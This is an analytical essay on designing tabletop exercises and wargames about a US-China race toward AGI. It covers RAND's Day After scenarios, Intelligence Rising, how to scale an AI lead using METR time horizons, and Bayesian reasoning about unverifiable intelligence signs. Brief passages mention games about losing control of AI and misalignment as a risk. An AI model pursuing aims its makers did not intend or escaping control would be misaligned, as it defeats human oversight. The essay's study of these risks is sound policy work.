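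When Molander and colleagues applied the method to information warfare in 1995, they ran the exercise six times in five months and revised it as they went. They noticed that the more time people spent on the subject, the more hard problems they saw. This helps if the aim is to educate officials. But it also means that the exercise partly shapes the views players hold at the end, so a sponsor shouldn't assume that officials who haven't played share those views.

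The AGI version is shorter. In each two-hour session, ten to 16 players go through the following steps:

1. An expert briefs the group on the crisis, and the players ask questions.
2. The facilitator, as National Security Advisor, leads a discussion of objectives, of options that the players' fictional staffs have prepared, and of what each option might lead to.
3. The story jumps ahead and usually gets worse. The expert briefs the group again, and the players advise the President on the new situation.
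4. The players look back at their first answers and say what they now think of them. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis, as the 1993 groups did on "the day before".

Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND's analysts turn the notes from several runs into three lists. *Key issues* are the judgements on which the players' advice depended. *Capabilities* are things the players wished the government had. *Playbooks* are plans they wished someone had written in advance. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, which Smith and colleagues describe, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. One issue was whether the government could shut down only the most dangerous machines. The matching capability was a targeted shutdown, arranged with the companies that make and operate the machines. The playbook was a plan for carrying out that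 shutdown without catastrophic effects on the public.

The lists are useful starting points for research, and the reports single out some priorities. Robot Insurgency names rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. But the players could ask for a new capability without giving up another, and the analysts also included needs that the discussion only implied. RAND has suggested running the scenario again and giving players some of these capabilities from the start. That would be a better test, because players who have a tool may find that it makes little difference.

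Girven reported that by October 2025 the programme's 52 runs had totalled more than 1,400 player hours. This comes to about 13 people playing for two hours in each run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, an undated web page, gives the newest total only as "hundreds of immersive simulations" and does not break it down by scenario. The number of runs per scenario matters more for weighing a particular finding. Two Moonshots had six runs and Robot Insurgency had four. Shenk and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario about an AI-designed virus that had ten runs, with 119 participants.

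### What a game without a rival leaves out

Players in Two Moonshots disagreed about how to respond to China's programme. According to Predd and colleagues, those most worried about falling behind wanted to hinder China or speed up American work, while those most worried about AI safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. The game had no Chinese team to respond to either proposal. Such a team might have discovered the plan to hinder its programme and retaliated, or accepted the offer of an understanding and then cheated. The exercise therefore shows what Americans might recommend in this situation, but not whether either approach would have worked.

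This was a deliberate trade-off. If every group meets the same second turn, the analysts can compare what the groups said, which is the advantage Millot and his co-authors wanted in 1993. An organiser could keep that advantage and still show the players how a rival might respond. Two or three people playing the Chinese leadership could wait in another room, receive the American group's advice after the first turn, and write down their response. The second turn would go ahead as planned, and the facilitator would read out the Chinese response at the end, so that the players learned whether they had misjudged their rival.

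### Who should play China

The ideal player for the Chinese side would be someone who has worked close to China's leadership, but such people are very hard to get. CSIS points out that a think tank in Washington struggles to get even an American general for a day. Chinese scholars or retired officials may agree to take part in an unofficial meeting, but they may feel obliged to repeat their government's public position. American officials may also hold back in front of them. Most games therefore rely on American or European specialists on China.

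The usual danger is that Americans playing China will think like Americans. They may treat the Politburo, the small group at the top of the Chinese Communist Party, as if it were the US National Security Council, or assume that it shares Washington's view of what AGI is and why it matters. A designer can check the notes for signs of this, such as a Chinese team that never mentions the Party's hold on power or whose options closely resemble the American team's. The opposite mistake is to play China as a villain who always escalates. CSIS complains that designers tend to choose the most frightening version of the opponent, which biases games towards war.

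A written brief helps if it sets out what Chinese leaders have said and done about AI and clearly marks where the designer is guessing. Giving the China role to specialists in some runs and generalists in others also helps. If both groups make similar moves, either knowledge of China matters little in this scenario or the design gives the specialists no chance to use it.

Some organisers now use an AI to play the rival state. On 21 July 2026, members of two committees of the US House of Representatives played Washington in a crisis over Taiwan, while an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. CSIS's *Red Kraken*, named after the agent, concludes that a trained agent can imitate Beijing effectively. This single exercise does not establish that, since CSIS reports no comparison between the agent's choices and those of Chinese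 officials or of people who study them. An agent trained on past operations may also be a poor guide to how Beijing would act in a situation with no precedent, such as a decisive AI lead.

### Companies and allies

Nobody plays the American company in Two Moonshots either. The officials can decide what help to offer it, but no chief executive can refuse their terms, exaggerate the system's abilities or threaten to move abroad. This is a serious gap, because private firms do most of the advanced research and know the most about their own systems. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), which draws partly on five RAND tabletop exercises, concludes that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of these systems in time. A company player should know things about the system that the officials do not, and should have a reason to keep them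 private.

Allied officials also notice things that Americans may not. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) used the Day After method in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials per session played members of their own Cabinets. In the scenario, criminals were exploiting a model whose developer the state had publicly backed and funded. To act against the developer, ministers had to admit that their own policy had failed. They also had to rely on the company's account of how dangerous its model was. The officials debated whether to share intelligence about the threat only with trusted partners or also with potential adversaries.

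In a game played only by Americans, "consult the allies" can be an option that has no drawbacks and always succeeds. A European team might ask for evidence that Washington is unwilling to share, or refuse to join an attack on a Chinese data centre. If the organiser can't fill a whole team, one experienced diplomat on the control team can refuse requests on the allies' behalf.

### How senior the players should be

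The four runs of Robot Insurgency had 50 places in total. Current or former principals (officials at the level of the National Security Council's top committee) filled seven, other current or former government staff filled ten, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the remaining 33. In the third run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior, while all 11 players in the fourth came from government. Smith and colleagues also changed the scenario slightly between runs. If the third and fourth groups had reached different decisions, it would have been hard to tell whether rank, experience or the revised scenario was responsible.

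Whether players need government experience depends on the question. A junior analyst who understands AI may be better than a former deputy secretary at spotting an overlooked technical problem. But someone who has advised a President knows how much an official will say in front of colleagues and which options a lawyer will block. Runs with experienced officials therefore deserve more weight as evidence of what the National Security Council would do. Games with high-ranking players are also the hardest to repeat, which is one reason RAND runs two-hour sessions that require no preparation.

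The way organisers recruit players can also bias the results. RAND began with officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, added agencies that AGI might affect, and then invited people whom others had recommended or who had shown an interest in AI. This is a reasonable way to find knowledgeable people, but the resulting group probably takes AGI more seriously than the principals at a real meeting would. Some of those principals might spend the first hour doubting the whole report. A game about whether officials would believe such a warning needs some players who share those doubts.

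Players may also withhold their views because of rank. If the most senior person speaks first, the others may simply agree, leaving only one opinion in the notes. Organisers can reduce this problem by having every player write down a recommendation before the discussion starts, which also shows who changed their mind.

### Adjudication by rules or by judgement

A Day After exercise needs little adjudication because the players' advice never takes effect. Once a second side can act, the organisers have to choose between rules and expert judgement to decide outcomes. Both depend on guesses about AGI, which show up differently in each.

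Red Kraken decided outcomes by rule. Each side divided tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software, and won a target by having three more tokens on it than the other side. The rule is easy to understand and treats every group alike. CSIS reports that the agent kept moving towards targets the Americans had left weakly defended, and presents this as a lesson about how China could use cyberattacks in a crisis.

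The rule may explain much of that result. Suppose each side has 20 tokens and the attacker can see the defences before choosing. If the defenders put two tokens on each of the ten targets, the attacker can put five on each of four targets and win all four. No other arrangement of the defenders' tokens would hold the attacker to fewer than four. Any competent attacker would look for the gaps under such a rule, whether or not it had studied Chinese doctrine.

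One sign of trouble with rules is that players discuss tokens instead of ports, or ask whether an idea is allowed instead of whether it would work. Another is that the outcome depends on a number nobody can justify. The organiser can test this by replaying the same moves with a required margin of two tokens and then four. If the winner changes, the organiser should say so in the report on the game.

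Expert umpires can handle a move that no rule anticipated, which is valuable when the technology is new. But an umpire who expects rapid progress may let a state with a six-week lead disable a rival's air defences, while a sceptic would give the same lead almost no effect. The signs of this problem are identical moves that succeed in one run and fail in the next, rulings that keep returning the story to the organiser's plan, and players who focus on persuading the umpire because that has become the way to win.

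A good precaution is to use two umpires who disagree about AI and have each write down a ruling, with reasons, before they talk. If their rulings differ, the organisers have found an assumption on which the result depends, and can play out both versions if there is time. Organisers can also use fixed rules for matters on which there is some evidence, such as how long it takes to replace damaged power equipment at a data centre, so that umpires can concentrate on questions on which there is none, such as whether a new system could break into a military command network.

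## Setting what an AI lead gives and how fast it grows

The designer has to decide what an AI lead gives a state, which might be better hacking, better weapons, faster economic growth or some mixture, and how fast AI capability grows. Without those decisions, umpires can't settle what a six-week lead does to a rival's air defences.

Suppose American players learn that a Chinese laboratory is four months ahead. If the control team has decided that a four-month lead brings a small gain in productivity, players who sabotage the laboratory will look reckless. If it has decided that the lead lets China disable American military communications, players who wait will lose. The briefing and the players could be identical in both games, so much of the result would come from a decision the designer made before play began.

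### The dispute over decisive leads

The case for a decisive lead usually depends on AI speeding up AI research. Once AI systems can do the work of the people who build them, the leading laboratory can use thousands of copies to develop a better system, then use that system to build the next. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that this could fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. The leader would then have superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, and could use it to design weapons. He compared a lead of one to three years at that stage to the American-led coalition's military advantage over Iraq in 1991.

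Other writers are more cautious. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) says AGI could reshape the balance of power, or yield "wonder weapons" able to overwhelm a country's intelligence systems and cyber defences. A JPMorganChase analysis describes American strategy as a bet that the most capable models will bring an unassailable advantage.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks what would follow. It concludes that a state with AGI would not automatically become dominant, because it would still have to turn AGI into wealth, power and influence. For that, the system would have to do particular valuable jobs more cheaply than the alternatives, which could sometimes prove unworkable.

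Matan Chorev of RAND reaches a similar conclusion in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*. He expects major powers to have more trouble than they hoped turning AI advantages into dominance, because they will still depend on others for resources and markets. But he also expects emerging powers to fall further behind, since none of them has all the chips, money, talent and energy that frontier AI requires. A lead might therefore be decisive against a middle-sized country but not against China or the United States, so a designer should specify which countries it is meant to be decisive against.

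Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, go further in *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025). They argue that there is no single threshold at which AI's economic or military effects suddenly arrive. Unlike a nuclear weapon, AI takes effect gradually, as organisations build products around it and change how they work, which can take decades. On this view, it may be unclear which state reached AGI first, and the answer might matter little even if it were clear.

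The argument from slow adoption is strong for the economy, where millions of firms have to change, but weaker for cyberattack. A state's hacking agency is one organization and can start using a new model as soon as it has the model and the computing power. Even so, Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations. He identifies three characteristics that have kept most of them tactical, and argues that AI will change all three, though not equally. A game that doubles every cyber effect when a state's AI doubles in capability would miss this unevenness.

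Nobody has observed an AI lead of the kind Aschenbrenner describes, so the dispute remains open. The sceptics have the better evidence about how technologies have spread in the past. Their case would weaken considerably if AI greatly sped up its own development, because the leader could then improve its AI faster than others could copy it. A designer has to say which view the game assumes, but doesn't have to decide who is right.

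Frelinger and Mueller attribute the danger of an all-out race to the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Players may hold that expectation whatever the game assumes about AI leads. Before play, organisers should therefore ask each player to write down how long a lead a state would need before its rivals could no longer resist it. If one player writes "three months" and another writes "never", that difference could explain a later disagreement about sabotage better than their ranks or politics.

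### Saying what a lead buys

CNAS describes five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China: economic growth and productive capacity, influence over the global information environment, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) or loss of control, and downstream political effects. Some of these could hurt the state that is ahead. A country that rushes an unreliable system into its armed forces may damage itself before it threatens anyone else. A game that treats every advance as a benefit therefore leaves out one of the main arguments for going slowly.

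The control team can write a short sheet for each kind of advantage, stating what the leader can now do, what else it needs and how long the effect takes. The table below gives the modest and decisive ends of the range for four such settings. A designer can mix them, so that AI might transform hacking within weeks in a game where it has hardly changed the economy.

| Advantage | What the leader needs besides the model | Modest setting | Decisive setting |
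|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Computing power and a way into the rival's networks | Attack and defence both speed up and largely cancel out | The leader repairs its own weaknesses and keeps exploiting the rival's |
| Military | Time to build equipment, test it and train people | Existing forces plan and aim better | The leader can find hidden submarines or disable nuclear command systems |
| Economic | Firms willing to adopt it, plus energy and machinery | Growth rises a little after some years | The leader outproduces the rival within the period of the game |
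| AI research | Computing power for experiments | The leader saves a few months, and the rival then copies its methods | The leader's progress keeps accelerating and the rival's does not |

Concrete statements of this kind work better than a card saying "China now has AGI". CNAS divides the future into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp, one has it, and both have it. These are convenient starting points for a scenario, but CNAS warns that the phases could be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe it arriving. Umpires can work from a card that says "China's system can find and repair most flaws in its own government networks within a day" even if the players never agree on whether the system counts as AGI.

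How a game measures the lead also matters. JPMorganChase contrasts the American bet on the most capable models with a Chinese bet that adoption, scale and the use of AI in physical systems will matter more. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it is not the guiding aim of China's AI community the way it is in Silicon Valley. If a game ranks states only by their best model, a Chinese team that invests in robots and factories will seem to be losing even when it is carrying out its strategy well. Tracking adoption separately avoids this. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game that covers deployment as well as development, with national leaders trying to integrate AGI into their societies amid economic, military and cultural difficulties.

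### How far behind is four months?

The usual starting point for setting the speed of growth is a measure from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

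METR originally reported that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period and 89 days for the period since 2024. In March, METR made a correction to its method that cut the horizons of some recent models by up to 20 per cent, so the doubling time since 2024 is probably a little longer than 89 days. Later estimates are close to four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using a stricter measure that requires success 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic, an AI company, gave "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

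Four months is therefore a reasonable middle setting, with seven months as the slow setting and 89 days as the fast one. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The strongest models have reached that level, so the test can no longer show clearly whether their progress is speeding up or slowing down.

The other number the designer needs is the lag. Defense One (2026), in an article about a war game involving cyberattacks on American infrastructure, quotes an estimate that China is "three to five months behind us". Four months is the middle of that range. If both states improve at the same steady rate, the leader's advantage in measured capability is

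2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

With a doubling time of seven months, a four-month lag gives 2^(4/7), or about 1.5. With a doubling time of four months it gives exactly 2, and with 89 days it gives about 2.6. The same formula shows how much each side improves during a turn:

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage with a four-month lag | Growth in a one-week turn | Growth in a one-month turn | Growth in a six-month turn |
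|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 1.5 times | 2% | 10% | 1.8 times |
| Four months | 2 times | 4% | 19% | 2.8 times |
| 89 days | 2.6 times | 6% | 27% | About 4 times |

Uncertainty about the lag widens the range further. Three months at the slow rate gives an advantage of about 1.3, while five months at the fast rate gives about 3.3. If an organiser tells players only that China is "a few months behind", they could assume very different advantages.

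As long as both sides grow at the same rate, the ratio of their capabilities stays the same. At the fast rate, both would be about 17 times more capable after a year, and the leader would still be 2.6 times ahead. The follower would gain each of the leader's capabilities four months later. The lead is therefore decisive only if the leader can use those four months to do something the follower can't undo, such as disabling the follower's weapons or data centres. Asking an umpire whether the leader could do this is much more useful than asking whether a 2.6-fold lead is large.

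The leader's advantage can grow if its AI speeds up its own development. Suppose both states begin with a doubling time of four months, and the leader is twice as capable. The leader's AI then cuts its doubling time to two months, while the follower's stays the same. Over the next year the leader doubles six times and the follower three times, so the advantage grows from twofold to 16-fold. A follower can catch up at once by stealing the leader's current model weights, if it has the computing power to run them, but it may fall behind again if it can't match the leader's next improvement.

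The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has run tabletop exercises about rapid progress of this kind. *AI 2027* (2025), its best-known scenario, drew on about 25 of them. In the scenario, AI first makes the leading American company's research 50 per cent faster, and later systems speed it up much more. China also steals one of the company's models. A game designer can use a stated multiplier for research speed in the same way, which makes the assumption visible and easy to change. But the same people, who expected rapid acceleration, produced both the exercises and the scenario, so events that appear in both are not independent evidence that a real race would go this way.

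### Why task length is not national power

There is no good reason to think that national power grows in proportion to METR's time horizon, so a rule that gives a state with twice the time horizon twice the cyber strength would be unfounded.

The measure mostly covers software tasks whose results someone can check. A military hacking team also has to find a way in, avoid defenders who are looking for it and work on systems it has never seen. Success half the time is useful if the model can try again, but much less so if the first failure alerts the target. The horizon also doesn't measure how many copies of a model a state can run. A state may get more from a million copies of a slightly weaker model than another gets from ten thousand copies of the best one.

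Doubling the horizon doesn't necessarily double the benefit, either. Suppose that breaking into a certain network takes a skilled person 20 hours. At the fast rate, a four-month lead could mean that one state's AI handles 26-hour tasks and the other's handles ten-hour tasks, so only the leader is likely to get in. If the job takes five hours, both can probably do it. The value of the lead depends on which tasks matter and how hard they are, and METR did not design its measure to determine that.

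Physical limits also delay the effects of AI progress. An AI may design a better missile in a week, but people still have to obtain the materials, build it and test it. Designers should use the doubling time to set how fast the models improve, and separate rules to set how long each improvement takes to produce a military or economic effect. They can then test whether the result depends on those separate rules, for example by delaying every military effect by a year and replaying the last turns.

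### Choosing the length of a turn

In a game with one-week turns and an 89-day doubling time, capability grows by about 6 per cent between decisions. Players will hardly notice this growth and may treat the technology as fixed. Eight turns cover less than two months, in which capability rises by a little over half, so a group could play all day without having to deal with a rival that keeps getting stronger.

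With six-month turns, each side's capability roughly quadruples between decisions. A follower that starts four months behind will pass the leader's present level before anyone can act again, so the period in which the leader might have used its advantage falls between two turns. A cyberattack that would take a week to unfold, with warnings, denials and emergency meetings, becomes one line in the next briefing. Shorter turns let players work through such a crisis but make the growth in capability hard to see.

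Long games also magnify any error in the doubling time. Over four years, or eight six-month turns, capability rises about 116-fold if it doubles every seven months, but more than 80,000-fold if it doubles every 89 days. Nobody knows what an 80,000-fold increase would mean, or whether growth could continue at that rate for four years. The designer of a game this long should state when growth slows down and why, instead of assuming a constant doubling time.

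One solution is to use turns of two lengths. Teams normally make choices about research, spending and diplomacy in turns of one to three months. When an attack or an alarming report arrives, the control team switches to turns of a day or a few days until the crisis ends. Capability grows according to the game's calendar throughout. Players will soon learn that a short turn means trouble, so the control team should also use short turns for some incidents that turn out to be harmless.

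Players also need help to picture the growth. Even the facilitators of Intelligence Rising admit that, after years of play, they still struggled to accept what continued rapid progress would imply. A team can plan around being told that last year's system needed a specialist to guide it through a job that the new one finishes overnight, but telling it that its AI has "improved by a factor of four" is unlikely to help.

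### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is one of the most heavily played games about an AI race, and it covers the long competition that a two-hour crisis exercise omits. It began in 2018 as unstructured role play. In 2019 its designers turned it into a structured game at a five-day workshop at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied large-scale risks. They revised it at a second workshop in February 2020, tested an online version that spring, and resumed games in person in 2022.

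Four or more teams play governments and companies, such as the United States, China, Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent, all trying to develop what the game calls radically transformative AI. Teams choose their research from a *technology tree*, a chart showing which advances must come before others. They can act publicly or in secret, so a company can announce a safety policy while ignoring it internally, and a government can negotiate with a partner while stealing its research.

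*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play. The evidence comes from structured interviews in which a specialist asked the three lead facilitators what they had seen. They identified twelve recurring patterns, several of which concern what a lead is worth and how governments respond to one.

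**Races end in confrontation.** Players often divide into national blocs, with American and Chinese companies each joining their own government. The losing side then uses military action to stop the other from deploying its AI. This finding is the most relevant to a crisis over a decisive lead.

Several teams often reach radically transformative AI at the same time. The facilitators call this "winners take all" and contrast it with a race that has a single winner.

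Theft of model weights or secret methods was among the most common events in all the games. Theft may help explain why teams finish close together, since it lets a follower catch up without repeating the leader's work.

**Cutting off chips slows progress but does not stop it.** Disruptions to the chip supply were also destabilising. Teams sometimes used force before the final stage, mostly over Taiwan, but this did not usually decide the outcome.

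Companies stress safety to governments but often give it low priority internally. Governments tend to respond slowly, and usually only after an incident.

**Cooperation is hard to achieve and hard to trust.** It usually requires a government to step in, by nationalising companies in China or partnering with them in the United States. Deception is common even after teams agree to slow down.

The remaining patterns include a scramble by every team for researchers, data and computing power, disputes between American companies and their government over autonomous weapons, and American elections that interrupt long-term plans.

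These patterns are valuable because they come from so many games, but the facilitators write "often" and "generally" without giving counts, so a reader can't tell whether the losing side attacked in ten games or thirty. The facilitators also helped create the game, and one of its stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so they may have remembered dramatic endings better than dull ones.

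The design probably also contributes to the military endings. The game gives every team the same goal and describes it as radically transformative, so players have good reason to think coming second will be disastrous. If the most advanced AI were only a very useful product, the losing side might decide that a war was not worth it. The tie between several winners could also depend on the technology tree. If every team can see the same route and each step requires about the same investment, teams with similar resources should finish at about the same time.

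An organiser could test both explanations. For the military endings, some groups could play a version in which the final technology takes five years to affect the balance of power, while others play the usual one. If losing teams still attacked in the delayed version, the pattern would be much stronger evidence about how people behave in a race. For the ties, the designer could make some research routes dead ends and hide which ones.

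Running the games also changed the facilitators' opinions. They became more worried that fears about AI could lead directly to war. They also grew more willing to accept China "winning", especially under an agreement that guaranteed the autonomy of Western states, and came to think that such guarantees for both democratic and non-democratic governments were critical to a good outcome. Their views draw on a great many games, but all of those games rested on similar assumptions about what the winner would gain.

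### A sudden lead in cyber capability

Cyber Surprise, one of RAND's Day After AGI scenarios, gives one state a large advantage in a single field almost overnight. RAND ran it six times in 2025. The players were RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national security officials. RAND reported the results in March 2026, and the newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* summarises that report.

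American intelligence discovers that China has an AI called LING MAO, which can analyse and write software and repair its weaknesses. As China begins to use it, US agencies start losing access to Chinese networks they had been able to enter for years. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Taiwan suffers severe disruption just before a typhoon that threatens its communications and chip production. The evidence points towards Beijing but does not prove that its leaders ordered the attacks.

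Many players wanted to respond aggressively. Some proposed sabotaging the Chinese system or using the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared, and others raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". They feared a lasting change in the balance of power and thought it could justify risking retaliation. They also complained that they knew too little about LING MAO and the progress of comparable American systems. They asked for playbooks on infrastructure protection, economic disruption and coordination with allies.

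LING MAO's first effect in the scenario is defensive. China uses it to repair its own networks, as any government is entitled to do, and this alone alarms Washington because its spying depended on the flaws. A designer who thinks only of offensive uses of AI would miss that better defence can look threatening to a rival that relied on getting in, and that it creates a deadline before anyone has attacked.

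That deadline also limits what we can infer from the players' aggression, because American access shrinks with each repair and the scenario therefore rewards acting early. Nor does the scenario test gradual growth, since even at a doubling time of 89 days, an AI would improve by only about 6 per cent during the week of the crisis. The players are responding to a jump that the designers wrote into the story, and to their own guesses about how long its effects will last.

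Predd and colleagues include Cyber Surprise in a later study of 26 games, which were played between June 2025 and February 2026 and covered five scenarios about losing control of AI. In the Cyber Surprise runs, experienced Americans found sabotage worth considering, but neither these runs nor the other Day After exercises can show whether sabotage would have worked.

A small change to the scenario would help show how much the lead itself matters. Designers could tell half the groups that an American system equal to LING MAO will be ready in four weeks, and the other half that it is at least a year away, keeping everything else the same. If both halves recommended sabotage equally often, the loss of access or the attacks would probably be driving the decision. If the groups expecting an equal system within weeks recommended it much less often, players were probably responding to how long they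 expected the lead to last. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a newer game that is also used to study how beliefs about the course and timing of AI development affect the risks players will take.

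## Representing progress that the other side cannot verify

The players in Cyber Surprise complained that they knew too little about LING MAO, and officials in a real crisis would probably have the same complaint. To study how people decide with so little information, the designer has to settle how advanced the rival's AI really is, even though the players can't find out. Otherwise nobody can tell afterwards whether a player who feared the worst had read the evidence well.

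### Keeping a record of what is true

Before play, the control team writes a record of the facts. It lists each side's actual capabilities and rate of progress, how much computing power each side has and what it uses that power for, and what its leaders intend. The team updates the record every turn and shows it to nobody until the game is over. During play, each side sees only signs of what the other is doing. If the United States is Blue and China is Red, Blue might receive the signs below, each of which could have an innocent or an alarming explanation.

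| Sign | Why it may mean that Red is close to AGI | Why it may appear anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Red has gathered its best researchers for a secret project | A new company is paying them more |
| Chip purchases | Red is preparing a very large training run | Red expects export controls and is stockpiling |
| Power use | A data centre has been training one model for months | The data centre is serving ordinary customers |
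| A leak | An insider has seen a breakthrough | The insider is mistaken, wants money or works for Red's intelligence service |
| A company's claim | Its engineers have tested the system | It wants investors or state support |

For each sign, the designer sets how often it appears when Red is close and how often it appears when Red is not. If these rates are 80 and 20 per cent, the control team can roll a ten-sided die and deliver the sign on a roll of 1 to 8 when Red is close, and on a 1 or 2 when Red is not. Some alarming reports will then be false, as they would be in real life. If every report in a game is true, players soon learn to believe whatever they receive.

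Before anyone speaks each turn, every player writes down how likely they think it is that Red is within a year of AGI. The organisers need to replace "AGI" with something an umpire could check, such as "a system that can do the work of Red's own AI researchers". Otherwise, two players may give different numbers only because they define AGI differently. Each side should also write down what it thinks the other believes. Karl Mueller argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, true or not. Leaders who fear that a rival will soon be able to disarm them could take preventive action even if no AI could make that possible. Comparing the two sides' answers may show, for example, that Blue was terrified of Red while Red thought it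 was losing.

The organisers can compare each stated belief with the truth and with the figure the evidence supported. Suppose a player puts the chance that Red is close to AGI at 64 per cent, and Red turns out to be years away. If the evidence supported 64 per cent, the player reasoned well and was unlucky. If it supported only 31 per cent, the player overestimated the danger by 33 percentage points, and would have done so even if Red had been close.

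The alarming case may be too rare to appear in a small number of runs. If the chance that Red is close is 10 per cent and the control team draws the truth at random for each run, there is a 53 per cent chance that none of six runs will contain a real breakthrough. The organisers can instead make the breakthrough real in half the runs. But players told to start from 10 per cent will then look too sceptical when compared with the truth, so the organisers should judge them only against the calculated figure.

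### The arithmetic of warning

Blue starts with a 10 per cent belief that Red is within a year of AGI. In 100 games that begin this way, Red would be that close in ten. Blue's analysts look for a sign that appears 80 per cent of the time when Red is close and 20 per cent of the time when it is not. They will see it in eight of the ten games where Red is close and in 18 of the other 90. Red is therefore close in eight of the 26 games in which they see the sign, or 31 per cent.

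A second sign with the same rates, from an independent source, would appear in 6.4 of those eight games and 3.6 of those 18. That makes ten games on average, and Red is close in 6.4 of them, so Blue's belief should rise to 64 per cent. The general rule is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × (rate when true ÷ rate when false).

Each sign here multiplies the odds by four. Blue's odds start at 1:9 (10 per cent), rise to 4:9 (31 per cent) after the first sign, and reach 16:9 (64 per cent) after the second.

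Now suppose that both reports come from the same source. An intelligence agency hears about a breakthrough from an engineer, and a week later a newspaper publishes the same engineer's account. The newspaper would have published it whether or not the engineer was right, so the story adds no evidence and Blue's belief should stay at 31 per cent. A player who counts it as new evidence will wrongly raise that belief to 64 per cent.

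Players often can't be sure whether two reports are independent. If there is an even chance that the second report merely repeats the first, it would appear 90 per cent of the time when Red is close (the average of 100 and 80) and 60 per cent of the time when Red is not (the average of 100 and 20). The second report then raises the odds that Red is close by half, and the players' belief goes from 31 to 40 per cent. Finding out where the second report came from is therefore very useful, since until players do, the right answer could be anywhere from 31 to 64 per cent.

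Looking for a sign and not finding it is also evidence. If Blue looks for the first sign and doesn't find it, its belief should fall from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent. Players are likely to overlook this, because briefings normally contain only what analysts have found. The control team can correct for this by adding a line to the briefing such as "we looked for unusual chip purchases and found none".

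A player's starting estimate also matters a great deal. After the same two independent signs, a player who began at 1 per cent should be at 14 per cent, and one who began at 30 per cent should be at 87 per cent. Both can reason perfectly and still disagree about whether there is an emergency. More signs would eventually bring their estimates together, but a crisis may not last long enough. Organisers who record only the final recommendation could mistake this difference in starting estimates for a disagreement about policy.

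### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. A month later the Gaither report, written by an advisory panel for President Eisenhower, warned of a growing Soviet missile threat. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In August 1958 an American intelligence estimate said the Soviet Union could have 100 missiles in service in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. The columnist Joseph Alsop wrote in 1959 that the Soviet Union would have 1,500 by 1963 and the United States 130. John F. Kennedy made the gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

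The missile gap favoured the United States. Early in 1961 Kennedy's new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, examined satellite photographs and found no sign of a large Soviet missile force. By September, American intelligence had cut its estimate to no more than 25 Soviet missiles, and the real number was probably four.

Khrushchev's boasts were a deliberate deception, and a game can represent this kind of deception by changing how often a sign of a breakthrough appears. Suppose the sign appears in 80 per cent of games with a real breakthrough, and Red's boasting raises its frequency in games without one from 20 to 60 per cent. Seeing the sign should then raise Blue's belief in a breakthrough only from 10 to 13 per cent. If Red instead hides its work so well that the sign appears in only 30 per cent of games with a breakthrough and 20 per cent of those without, failing to see it should lower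 Blue's belief only from 10 to 9 per cent. The Red team should be able to choose between boasting and hiding, because a state may want to look strong if it fears attack, or harmless if it fears sabotage. Blue's players should know that Red has this choice, but not which option it took.

Officials disagreed openly about Soviet missile numbers, so groupthink, in which members of a close group suppress their doubts in order to agree, only partly explains the missile gap. In January 1960 the Air Force's representatives thought the Soviet Union might have more than 800 missiles by 1963, well above the CIA's figures, and the Air Force stood to gain money and missiles if the threat was real. But many estimators assumed that Moscow would build about as many missiles as it could. Soviet leaders instead built few of their first model, which took many hours to prepare for launch and was easy to attack,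 and waited for a better one. Blue could make the same mistake if it relied on chip purchases and power stations, which show how large a training run Red could carry out but not whether it has decided to.

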